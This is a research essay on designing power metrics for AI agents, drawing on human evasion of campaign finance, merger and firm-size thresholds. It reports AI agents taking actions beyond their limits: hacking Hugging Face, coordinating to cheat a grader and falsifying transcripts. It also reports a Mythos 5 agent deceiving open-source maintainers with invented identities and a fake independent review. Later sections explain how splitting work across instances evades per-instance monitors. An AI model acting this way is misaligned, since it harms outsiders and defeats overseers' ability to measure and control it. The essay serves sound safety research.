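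The result of a per-instance influence score would have depended on what it counted. The 70,000 messages and files average about 58 per agent over five days, which could pass for ordinary teamwork. The coordinator would have stood out because it sent hundreds of assignments. The agent that found the credentials, and later a way to extract data from Hugging Face, might not have stood out, because its importance came from a few discoveries. Even a score based on causal responsibility could have been low for that agent, since its degree of responsibility would have been 1/21 if 20 others had been about to make the same discovery.

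A group-level measure would probably have revealed the most. All the agents worked for one operator on one test, so it would have been fairly easy to decide which instances to group. A count of agents in contact with each other would have passed 50 by early on July 9, two days before the attack.

OpenAI had already received a crude warning of this kind on July 4, when the combined activity of earlier agents caused an outage in the shared system and prompted a security investigation. OpenAI worked to close the security hole the agents had used, replaced the system with a fresh copy and allowed testing to resume on July 7. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day. A high group reading can prompt a review, but reviewers still have to work out what the group is doing and how.

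Joint empowerment would have been less useful as an alarm. It assumes perfect coordination, so it would have been enormous from the moment OpenAI launched the agents, whether or not they ever contacted each other. It would also have overstated their success, since by July 13 the agents had broken into Hugging Face but had still not found a general way to fool the grader.

These readings also can't show that agents would split their work to avoid a limit. OpenAI started all the instances, and they worked together because it helped them cheat. But the attack shows that separate instances can form a group without their operator's permission, and an agent under a per-instance cap could exploit that.

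### AISI's 122 test runs

The second incident involved fewer agents but more direct contact with outsiders. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test on seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent cases.

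That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes AISI's technical report on his blog, the agent seems to have mistakenly believed that the project was connected to its task. It emailed both maintainers under invented names. After someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It posted the review a few minutes after its denial so that the two would not look coordinated. The Decoder reports that it also switched to Danish to deceive a Danish-speaking maintainer. A maintainer rejected the code.

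AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI does not know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed more restraint in a similar situation. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked for consent on the message board. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea, although both belonged to a group that was hacking other organisations' systems. Whether agents turn to people may therefore depend on their inhibitions as well as on what a metric doesn't count.

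It isn't clear how common such behaviour is. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found only the four incidents it already knew about. That search did not cover the AISI case and looked only for cases at least as serious as those four, so the figures aren't comparable with AISI's 10 in 122. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempts unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

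### What metrics would have shown in AISI's tests

These readings are also inferred. A permission count would probably have given all 122 runs similar scores, because AISI had deliberately granted internet access. An agent that opens an account on a code-sharing site can propose changes to a project, but only the maintainers can accept them. The score would hardly have changed while the agent was pressing a maintainer to accept its proposal.

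An influence score based on results would have been close to zero for the most serious run, about the same as for an agent that contacted nobody, because the maintainer refused the code. It would not have been exactly zero, because a suspicious member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the project's history would have shown a human decision backed by an apparently independent reviewer. Unusual traffic leaving AISI's systems raised the alarm on the last day of the activity. A score that counted attempts would have flagged the run much sooner, provided the overseer could tell that the fake accounts belonged to the agent.

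The result of a group-level measure would have depended on how AISI grouped the activity. Grouping by online account would have counted one agent as several people, while grouping by test run would have fixed that but missed a connection between runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used those accounts, which gave them power that didn't appear in the permissions AISI had given them. A total taken only over the instances running at one moment would also have missed this connection, because the accounts remained available after the agent that created them had stopped.

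## How people and firms have responded to limits on their own power

For decades, laws have capped what a donor may give a candidate, imposed extra duties on companies above a certain size, and required government review of large mergers. Researchers have collected data on how people and firms responded. These data are direct evidence about how people game measures of their own power and influence, but only indirect evidence about AI agents.

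### Where political money goes

The law professors Issacharoff and Karlan (1999) argued in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* that limits on political money mostly redirect it. They worried that it would move from candidates and parties, who answer to voters, to groups that don't. In terms of the two-channel model, this means that the channels are substitutes and the unmeasured one does more harm.

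US law caps what a company's political action committee, the fund through which it supports candidates, can give each candidate, but it doesn't cap spending on lobbying. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele found that firms constrained by the cap spend between $549,000 and $1.6 million more on lobbying per election cycle, over 100 times the cap. According to a Cato Institute brief summarising their research, such spillovers can be larger than the problem the rules were meant to solve, and other routes to influence, such as targeted charitable giving, are harder to observe.

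These sums are too large to be just the money diverted by the cap. Perhaps lobbying comes in expensive units, such as a year's retainer for a law firm. Or the firms that reach the cap may want more influence of every kind, a possibility the researchers tried to rule out statistically.

State bans on corporate political spending held back some money rather than only redirecting it. In 2010, the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision struck down bans on corporate independent spending, meaning spending for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. About half the states had such bans, and Spencer and Wood (2014), in *Citizens United, States Divided*, used the other half as a control group. Independent spending rose in both groups between 2006 and 2010, but more than twice as much in the states that lost their bans. Nearly all the new money went through nonprofits and political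 committees with weak disclosure, which supports Issacharoff and Karlan's concern about who ends up spending it.

Contribution limits also seem to have some effect. States with them tend to have less campaign spending, and later incumbents win by smaller margins, although the incumbents who passed the limits were affected less. Researchers still disagree about how much campaign finance rules matter overall, but these results don't fit the strongest hydraulic claim, that every blocked dollar reappears elsewhere.

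### Mergers below the reporting threshold

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires firms to notify two federal agencies before a merger above a certain size, and then wait while the agencies review it. The size limit works like a threshold on a power metric, in that crossing it triggers oversight but doesn't change whether the merger is legal.

In 2001, Congress raised the main threshold for reporting mergers from $10–15 million to $50 million, and notifications fell by 70 percent. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared the newly exempt deals with larger deals that had to be reported both before and after the change. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply among those deals, but other mergers of the same size did not. No similar gap appeared among the larger deals. According to the American Economic Association's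 *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the change concentrated more than $50 billion of US output over ten years.

After the threshold for merger review changed, firms that no longer expected a review went ahead with mergers they had avoided under the old threshold. Most of this isn't gaming, and it is better evidence that the old threshold had deterred such mergers.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the change increased merger activity but disputes that it did harm. Wollmann counted two firms as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and such codes usually cover far more than one market. In 16 of 19 price-fixing cases in which the code seemed to fit the market well, the industry was at least ten times the size of the affected market. The agencies also blocked only 13 mergers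 a year before the change and 9 a year after it, too few to show whether the change caused the drop. A later study, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, associates the change with a shift towards same-industry deals, as Wollmann's result would suggest, but also towards larger deals. It finds different patterns in manufacturing and services.

Better evidence of gaming comes from deals priced just under the threshold. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), Kepler, Naiker and Stewart report an unusually large number of such deals between 2001 and 2019. The full article, which has the same title, reports 28 to 45 percent more than expected. The cluster moved with the threshold when the government adjusted it each year. It did not appear around the following year's threshold, or in the hotel and real estate industries, whose deals are always exempt.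 A general preference for deals of a certain size can't explain that pattern.

The contracts suggest that firms did this by displacement, as defined earlier, moving part of the payment from the price, which counts toward the threshold, into benefits that are counted poorly or not at all. Buyers paid a smaller premium over the target's market value, but were more likely to keep its chief executive, extend its directors' insurance and accept more of the risk of undisclosed problems. They also used more earnouts, which are later payments that depend on the target's performance and leave room for judgement about what the deal is worth.

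Deals of this kind were more likely to involve direct competitors, especially in the same state and in concentrated industries. Other rivals' share prices rose when the deals were announced, and retail prices rose afterwards, as one would expect if competition had weakened.

Firms also hide the prices of their deals. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found that deals with unpublished values increased by nearly 50 percent relative to other deals after 2001. Antitrust agencies can still challenge an exempt merger if they hear about it, so publishing its price is risky. He recovered some of the missing prices from annual accounts, in which public companies must report their total cash spending on acquisitions. If a firm reports $60 million for two deals and has published a price of $25 million for one, the other cost $35 million. Most of the hidden prices fell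 between about $10 million and $100 million, so firms would have had to report most of those deals under the rules before 2001.

### One manager with several funds

Private equity firms raise money from investors and use it to buy and manage companies. They often buy a company through several funds at once, and merger rules may treat each fund as a separate buyer.

Asil, Barrios and Wollmann (2023), in *Misaligned Measures of Control*, give the example of a $200 million purchase when the threshold was $101 million. If the largest of four funds takes 45 percent, its share is worth $90 million, so no fund crosses the threshold and nobody has to report the deal. The threshold that matters in practice is:

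Effective threshold = legal threshold / largest fund's share

In this case it is $101 million / 0.45, or about $224 million. If the target is a partnership or limited liability company, the purchase is reportable only if one buyer gains a right to at least half its profits, or to at least half its assets if it is wound up. Four funds with the same manager can therefore take a quarter each and buy it at any price without reporting. The manager can then buy the target's main competitor in the same way.

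The rules add up holdings under a common parent, but they identify the parent by ownership. Usually no single investor owns half of a fund, so each fund counts as its own parent even though one firm manages them all. Asil and colleagues found that for deals between about $100 million and $500 million, the notification rate was more than 25 percentage points lower for private equity buyers than for public companies.

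The gap doesn't prove that private equity firms split their purchases to avoid review. They use several funds to reduce taxes, share risk and distribute fees, and would probably do so even without merger rules. A per-unit metric can miss joint power even when nobody is trying to evade it, as with the 40 instances that each refunded one customer.

Asil, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Are Private Equity Funds Liable for Anticompetitive Acquisitions?*, write that researchers and agencies are now uncovering previously unnoticed purchases of competitors. But undoing a completed merger is slow. In one case from before the merger notification law, the government took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times to reverse a gas company's purchase of its only potential rival.

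### French companies with 49 employees

Many French labour laws apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. These companies must, for example, share profits with their staff and set up a works council to represent them. Far more companies declare 49 employees than 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, treated this as evidence that companies stay small to avoid the rules. Using data from 1995 to 2007, they estimated that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour and reduced welfare by 3.4 percent of GDP, or by 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

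*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation for the spike in the number of French companies with 49 employees. The usual figures come from the workforce size that employers write on their tax returns. When the researchers recalculated it from payroll records, using the same definition, the spike disappeared.

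Companies often report the wrong number of employees, but honest mistakes can't explain the difference, because the share that reports too few jumps from about 50 to 70 percent around the threshold. Companies with 50 employees become much more likely to leave out exactly one, those with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that each declares 49 and stays below the threshold on paper while it keeps growing.

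Companies risk little by misreporting their workforce on the tax return, because the number doesn't affect their taxes and no inspector relies on it. But it is often the only public figure for a company's size, so unions and employees use it to decide whether they can demand a works council. The share of companies with a works council jumps from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared workforce passes 49, so in practice the law's effect depends on the declared number instead of the legal headcount.

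This weakens the 3.4 percent estimate, which assumes that companies above the threshold obey the rules and that the missing ones really stayed small. Some companies may still limit their hiring, but the payroll records show little sign of it.

### Straw donors and unregistered advisers

A donor who has reached a legal limit can ask other people, known as straw donors, to give and then repay them. In 2012, the commentator Dinesh D'Souza gave $20,000 to a Senate candidate this way, when the limit was $5,000 per person across the primary and general elections. Campaign records listed the $20,000 under the names of the people he had repaid. He pleaded guilty in 2014. Cases like this don't show how common the method is, because successful straw donations look like ordinary ones.

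Lobbying rules leave room for legal avoidance. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, people must register as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their time for a client over three months on lobbying. An adviser who lobbies for 30 hours can stay below 20 percent by doing 121 hours of other work for the same client. A former senator who tells clients whom to call, but leaves the calls to them, doesn't need to register.

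The Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in US politics, examined people who reported lobbying in 2011 but not in 2012. Nearly half still worked for the same employer. Some may have changed roles, so that share is an upper limit on how many kept the same job but stopped reporting.

### Rules against splitting and evasion

One response is to count related parties together. US securities law, for example, treats investors who agree to act together as a single owner when applying the rule that stakes above 5 percent must be disclosed. This covers cooperation without common ownership, which the merger rules miss, but regulators have to prove that the investors agreed.

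In 2011, the merger agencies tried to close part of the private equity gap with an "associates rule", which requires buyers to disclose certain competing businesses held by other funds under the same manager. But the rule applies only to deals that are already reportable, so it didn't bring any exempt deals under review. Wollmann notes in *How to Get Away with Merger* that a Texas court struck down a broader reporting form introduced under President Biden, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has appealed and is considering a new rule.

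Regulators can also count more kinds of payment toward the threshold for reporting an acquisition. The FTC examined years of unreported acquisitions by the five largest US technology firms and found that some would have crossed the threshold if the rules had counted debt, deferred pay and payments tied to later milestones.

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The computing total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't lower it by dividing training into stages. It is too early to know how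 firms will respond, but the private equity cases suggest that much will depend on whether courts read "control" as ownership or as management.

Other laws prohibit evasion itself. The merger rules forbid arrangements made to avoid notification, but Asil and colleagues find that almost any tax or financing purpose seems enough to justify an arrangement.

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must add together any transactions they know a customer made on the same day. Breaking up a larger sum to avoid the report, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money was legally obtained. In the best-known case, Waldemar Ratzlaf tried to pay $100,000 of a casino debt in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report it, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors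 had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove such knowledge the same year.

The offence of structuring is broad enough to catch harmless people too. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of 278 structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in 91 percent of them. Some small businesses make frequent deposits under $10,000 for ordinary reasons, such as an insurance policy that covers only that much cash. In 2019, Congress barred the IRS from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from an illegal source or was structured to hide another crime.

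Beneficial-ownership rules require companies to name the people who own or control them, which makes intermediaries easier to trace. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 covers anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company or has substantial control over it, so splitting up the shares isn't enough to hide someone who still runs the company. The rule has had little chance to work, because the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States in March 2025.

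### A limit that worked where it applied

Wollmann's study of kidney dialysis avoids some of the weaknesses that Stapp found in the earlier work. Patients need treatment several times a week and use nearby clinics, so the local market is easy to identify, and their health is a direct measure of harm. A market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. These values are far below any reporting threshold, so one clinic can buy the other without notifying anyone.

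About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and only half of those changes had to be reported. The FTC prevented around 300. Among the reportable purchases that would have most concentrated a local market, it forced buyers to give up almost 90 percent of the clinics. Among purchases exempt from reporting, it forced them to give up almost none, even when one company would have gained a monopoly.

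After purchases that were exempt from reporting and greatly increased concentration, patient survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and the hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64 percent. Wollmann estimates that requiring reports for every purchase would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the agencies $10 million. The estimate excludes the companies' compliance costs and assumes that the agencies would have policed small deals as effectively as large ones.

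Some firms evade merger review, as the cluster of deals below the threshold shows. But the reviews prevented most of the harmful dialysis purchases that the agencies saw, and the rise in mergers after 2001 suggests that the reviews had discouraged many more. A threshold can therefore be worth having even if some of those it covers evade it.

### How far the comparison reaches AI agents

People who evade a limit often need others to keep quiet. A donor who wants to give a candidate $100,000 under the current limit of $3,500 per election needs 28 other people to give part of the money in their own names. If each has a 2 percent chance of revealing the scheme, there is a 43 percent chance that at least one does. All of them also risk prosecution, so some will refuse to help.

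An AI agent that needs 28 more instances of itself may only have to start them. The copies might share its goal, and they have no savings or reputation to lose. But they can't serve as 28 donors, because each donor has to be a legal person. Copies help most when a limit applies to each instance, session or account, and new ones are easy to create.

Evasion also takes firms time and money. Buyers that keep a deal below the merger threshold have to offer the seller something else, and lawyers have to draft the contract. An agent that learns of a cap could change its plan within seconds. If evasion takes so little effort, more agents may attempt it than one would expect from the human figures, although an agent trained to respect the purpose of its limits may never try.

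The overseer of an AI system can keep more complete records than researchers have had on firms. Askenazy and colleagues had to rebuild headcounts from payroll data, and Wollmann had to infer prices from annual accounts, but an operator can store every command and message an agent sends. The operator can also run the same agent on the same task under a different cap, which no regulator can do with a company.

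Those records are useful only if the agent can't change them. The French payroll data were reliable partly because errors carried heavy fines and payroll software produced the declarations automatically. The number on the tax return was unreliable because the company wrote it and nobody checked it. A log that an agent can edit, such as the transcripts some agents falsified during the Hugging Face incident, is more like the tax return.

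## What the evidence implies for designing power metrics

Overseers of AI agents can choose what a power metric counts, whose power it adds up, and what happens when the reading is high. Almost no study has trained a capable agent under a power penalty and looked for displacement, so the arguments for each choice rely on theory, experiments with other proxies, and evidence of how people have responded to metrics.

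### What to count

A ledger of the office agent's own purchases gives the agent a reason to buy in other ways. A count of all the equipment that arrives, whoever ordered it, stays the same if the agent orders through colleagues, splits the order or sets up a helper. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes a similar choice in nutrition research. Asking people what they eat is easy, but the answers are inaccurate and people can falsify them, so scientists can measure food intake or micronutrients instead.

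Counting results takes more work, because the overseer has to estimate how much equipment would have arrived without the agent. Counting people's options takes even more. The metric in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* needs a model of how people behave given each goal they might have, and another of how the world responds. The paper leaves large-scale estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper. A capable agent could exploit errors in either model. Counts of results also miss power that an agent holds but hasn't used, so overseers still need something like a permission count.

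A rough measure of a channel the metric leaves out can be worth adding. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, the school is under pressure to cut science and art. Manheim argues that even a biased measure of those subjects would reduce that pressure. An overseer could likewise count the agent's requests to staff, even though many would be harmless. But the agent could also game each new measure, and the overseer would have to check it.

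### Whom to count

A limit on each instance fails when an agent or its operator can start more instances. One remedy is to attach the limit to whatever the agents affect. If a firm caps its agents' combined equipment orders at $400 a month, extra instances don't raise the cap, and the firm doesn't have to decide which instances share a goal.

When no single account shows the full effect, the overseer can group instances by operator and task, count each shared permission once, and include accounts or helpers that earlier instances left behind. Securities law treats investors who agree to act together as one owner. A rule for AI could go further and presume that instances are acting together if they share credentials or exchange messages, unless their operator shows otherwise. The rule should be based on who directs the instances as well as who owns them, to avoid the gap that merger rules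 leave for private equity.

Pooling restricts honest parallel work, because forty instances that each refund one customer use as much of the limit as forty that split one order. Operators would therefore need a way to request a higher limit. Riedl's instances coordinated without exchanging messages, so no rule based on visible links between instances will find every group. A cap on the equipment budget doesn't require finding the group, but it protects only that budget.

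### Penalty, threshold or monitor

A penalty on a power metric rewards an agent for any change that lowers the metric, so penalties suit metrics that are hard to lower without giving up power. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* similarly argues that more robust misalignment detectors are more useful to iterate or train against.

Agents have less reason to game a threshold they can comfortably meet. In a comment on *when to use quantilization*, an online essay about optimising less hard, a reader imagines paying teachers by their students' test scores. If pay rises with every point, all teachers gain by teaching to the test. With a pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning can expect to pass without doing so, while bad teachers still have a reason to. But if a spending cap is below what honest work requires, every agent has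 a reason to game it, much like the agents in the Hugging Face incident that had impossible tasks. Overseers should therefore set caps with some slack and let agents ask for more.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* argues for using detectors as monitors. In one example, a woman looking for a French speaker asks people to translate a phrase, and the first person who can translate it does speak French. Bob instead puts up a poster offering £1 million to the first person who asks for the money in French. People who don't speak French use ChatGPT to ask, so his test no longer identifies French speakers. Training against a power metric is like putting up the poster, because it gives the agent a reason to find any way to pass the test.

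Validation works badly if harmless models are rare and the test is weak. If only 1 percent of models are harmless, and harmless models are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2 percent chance of being harmless. Even when developers keep a test out of training, they select for models that pass it whenever they retrain a model that fails. They can limit this selection by fixing the number of retries in advance, recording every failure, and replacing a test once it has influenced several decisions.

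In a reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect proxies for alignment, and argues that some are better used in training and others kept out of it so developers can still use them for measurement. For power, this suggests that developers could train on a permission count and reserve an independent estimate of total influence to check the result.

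### Fixed limits on access

Some limits can be set without estimating the agent's power. If the office agent can only choose one of eight approved suppliers for each order, each choice carries at most 3 bits of information. Twenty orders carry at most 60 bits, far fewer than a single free-text message can carry. An agent with so few choices also has few ways to game anything.

The restriction prevents some useful work, because the agent can't negotiate, explain an unusual request or find a cheaper supplier. It also works only if the limits have no gaps like the one the Hugging Face attackers used. And the number of bits doesn't measure how much is at stake in a choice, since one of the eight suppliers might be a fraud. Fixed limits therefore make the most sense for actions where a single mistake is serious, such as issuing login credentials, moving large sums or editing the records behind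 the metric.

### How hard to optimise

Another option is to limit how hard the agent searches for a low reading. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's version of this idea, the quantiliser. A quantiliser takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as those an experienced purchasing clerk might choose, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

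Suppose one of the clerk's plans in 1,000 involves talking a colleague into handing over her login, and this plan scores best because it is cheap and barely registers on the metric. An agent that maximises its score would choose it every time. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 would choose it one time in 100. In general:

Chance of an action under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × its chance under the trusted distribution

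The quantiliser's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times the clerk's. According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that quantilising achieves the highest expected score possible under a given limit on how far any action's probability can rise.

The guarantee assumes that actions can be much worse than they look but not much better. If hidden benefits can also be huge, a quantiliser may discard the rare action that produces most of the benefit. The essay concludes that in this case only imitating the trusted distribution has a guaranteed lower bound. If hidden losses are limited, even taking the best-scoring action has a guaranteed lower bound. Fixed access limits can therefore make strong optimisation safer by capping the possible losses.

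*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. A distribution based on human clerks will include some gaming, because clerks sometimes get round spending caps too. If they do so on 5 percent of orders, and those plans score best, a quantiliser that samples from the top 10 percent of plans (q = 0.1) will do so half the time. The guarantee also weakens when agents make many separate choices. With q = 0.1, each of three instances can be up to 10 times as likely as a clerk to take a given action, so a combination of their actions can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it was among three clerks. Quantilising over the whole group's plan would avoid this, but few developers will have enough examples of trusted groups at work.

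The soft maximisation in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* has no such ceiling. With b = 5, if the metric overrates an action by 4 bits, that action becomes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely relative to the alternatives. Soft maximisation helps when errors are small and widespread, but it gives little protection against a large error that the agent has found.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that weaker optimisation may not be worthwhile, because it restricts the agent's planning on every task, including harmless ones. It also discusses training that ignores outcomes beyond a short time horizon. It cites work by Farquhar and others showing that this approach, combined with feedback on whether an overseer approves of each step, can prevent multi-step reward hacking in language model agents. An office agent trained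 this way would get no reward for building a helper that only becomes useful next month, unless the overseer approved of building it. The agent would also learn less from the delayed results of good plans.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers can also penalise an agent for departing from trusted behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that a proxy reward correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions of a base policy. They define reward hacking as when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy under normal driving, but a system that maximises it blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while other drivers wait indefinitely.

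Their main theorem limits how badly this can go:

Gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The formula measures each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. χ² is the average, across the new policy's situations and actions, of how many times more common they are than under the base policy, minus 1. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.41. If the same proxy gain requires χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy.

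For a power metric, the proxy would be task reward minus the power penalty, and the true reward would be task reward minus the harm caused by the agent's actual power. The correlation r between the two could be high among clerks who mostly place their own orders. But to estimate r, the developer must measure actual power accurately for at least a sample of trusted behaviour.

The table shows the true reward (higher is better) after training in four simulated environments. Both limits use χ² to compare the agent with the base policy. One compares only their choices in each situation, while the other also compares how often they reach each situation.

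| Environment | Base policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

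In the insulin simulation, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less each time looks close to the base policy, but the patient's glucose eventually leaves the healthy range. An office agent could similarly take over a budget through requests that each look ordinary. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each limit at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a real developer couldn't observe.

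In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train against the worst true reward that fits the correlation. In the first example above, their bound guarantees a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.41. They report that their method has better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a version of their method also shows which features the worst case depends on. That could help an overseer find a metric's weak points, but only among those known features.

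Both guarantees apply only to policies that stick to actions the base policy sometimes takes. For other policies, Liu and colleagues note, the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward can be. This matters for power metrics because the worrying behaviour, such as hiring strangers or planting a helper, is often something no trusted clerk has ever done.

Language model training usually measures the departure by KL divergence, which grows much more slowly than χ² as an action becomes unusual. An agent that always takes an action with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 bits, but a χ² of 999. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL limit becomes unreliable for advanced agents when the base policy is a learned prediction of trusted behaviour. The real clerk might never hire a stranger, but her records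 can't prove that, so a model trained on them has to give hiring one some probability. The paper supports the theory with an experiment on a language model, though it says current systems are too weak to show the exact failure. It proposes replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends both limiting drift and changing the reward, because reducing optimisation pressure doesn't fix an unreliable signal.

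### Several metrics, audits and secrecy

Using several metrics helps if they fail in different ways. In the earlier example of 100 training runs, the monitor passed 10 harmless models and 9 power-seeking ones, so 53 percent of those that passed were harmless. A second, equally good test with independent errors would raise this to 92 percent. If the second test catches only half of the 9 that the first missed, the figure is 69 percent, and if both tests read the same falsified transcript, it may stay at 53 percent. Developers could measure this overlap by training a model against one metric and checking how much worse the others become at detecting the remaining power-seeking.

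Any power metric is harder to game when it uses records the agent can't edit. For example, mail server logs and supplier invoices are better sources than the agent's own summary. Keeping these records takes storage and somewhat reduces staff privacy, and they still leave out unlogged phone calls.

Random audits make splitting a plan across instances less attractive. If an overseer examines 5 percent of instances at random, an agent that works alone has a 5 percent chance of being examined, but if a plan is spread over 40 instances, the chance that at least one is examined rises to 87 percent. The overseer still has to recognise that instance's small purchase as part of a larger plan, which takes much more work than reading a score.

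Secrecy also makes gaming harder. The Hugging Face attackers had read the paper about their test, and a published power metric may likewise end up in a model's training data. Manheim's options include keeping a metric secret, choosing it after the work is done, and randomising how much each part counts. Secrets leak or become guessable with repeated use, so he considers them most useful when used only once, like exam questions that change every year.

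All three reduce fairness, or at least the appearance of it. The agent's claim to fairness may be weak, but its developer needs to know which rules the agent must meet, and the public needs to be able to check that overseers apply them. Secrecy also lets overseers hide poor results, and they have more reason to do so if they are judged by those results. Manheim suggests announcing the process in advance, limiting any later choice to parts of a metric that were listed beforehand, and having an uninvolved third party make that choice. For power metrics, a regulator could publish the goal and a list of possible tests, have an outside assessor draw some at random, then publish the drawn tests with their results and retire them.

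### A test for displacement

The most direct check is to measure total influence independently, with and without the penalty:

Displaced share = 1 − (fall in total influence / fall in measured influence)

Suppose a firm randomly assigns its offices to have no agent, an unpenalised agent or a penalised one. Relative to no agent, the unpenalised agent adds 5 units of recorded influence and 8 units of total influence, as judged by purchases and staff decisions. The penalised agent adds 2 recorded units and 6 in total. The penalty has cut recorded influence by 3 units but total influence by only 2, because unrecorded influence rose by 1. The agent has therefore displaced one third of the reduction. A share above 1 means the penalty has increased total influence. The share is negative if total influence falls by more than recorded influence, which suggests that unrecorded influence depended on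 the recorded kind.

The test can fail if its estimate of the total also misses some influence. If it detects only 60 percent of the extra unmeasured unit, the total seems to fall by 2.4 and the displaced share looks like 20 percent instead of 33. *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97 percent pass rate means something very different if a test's sensitivity is 60 percent rather than 99. The firm can estimate its test's sensitivity by telling some agents to work through colleagues and checking how much of that influence the test finds. But influence that an agent hides on its own initiative may be harder to detect.

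If the fall of 2 has a standard error of 0.5, the displaced share could plausibly be anything from about zero to two thirds, even if the measured part has no error. The penalty may also make the agent less capable, and the resulting loss of influence would hide displacement. Comparing how well the two versions do on tasks where the penalty doesn't apply would help to reveal any loss of capability.

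Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Embedded Agency* notes that adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating a measure, and that adversaries produced by a system's own optimisation appear only once that optimisation is powerful enough. A clean result for one model is therefore weak evidence about a more capable successor. The displacement test also becomes another target if the developer keeps adjusting the penalty until the displaced share looks small.

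### Better definitions against capable agents

Better definitions have already removed some flaws. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* requires that adding an impossible goal leaves a person's measured power unchanged. This rules out a simple average over goals, which anyone could lower by adding impossible ones. Turner's repairs to attainable utility preservation also closed several loopholes. But most of the gaming described so far exploits gaps that an axiom can't fill, such as an incomplete list of the people an agent affects or an inaccurate model of how they behave.

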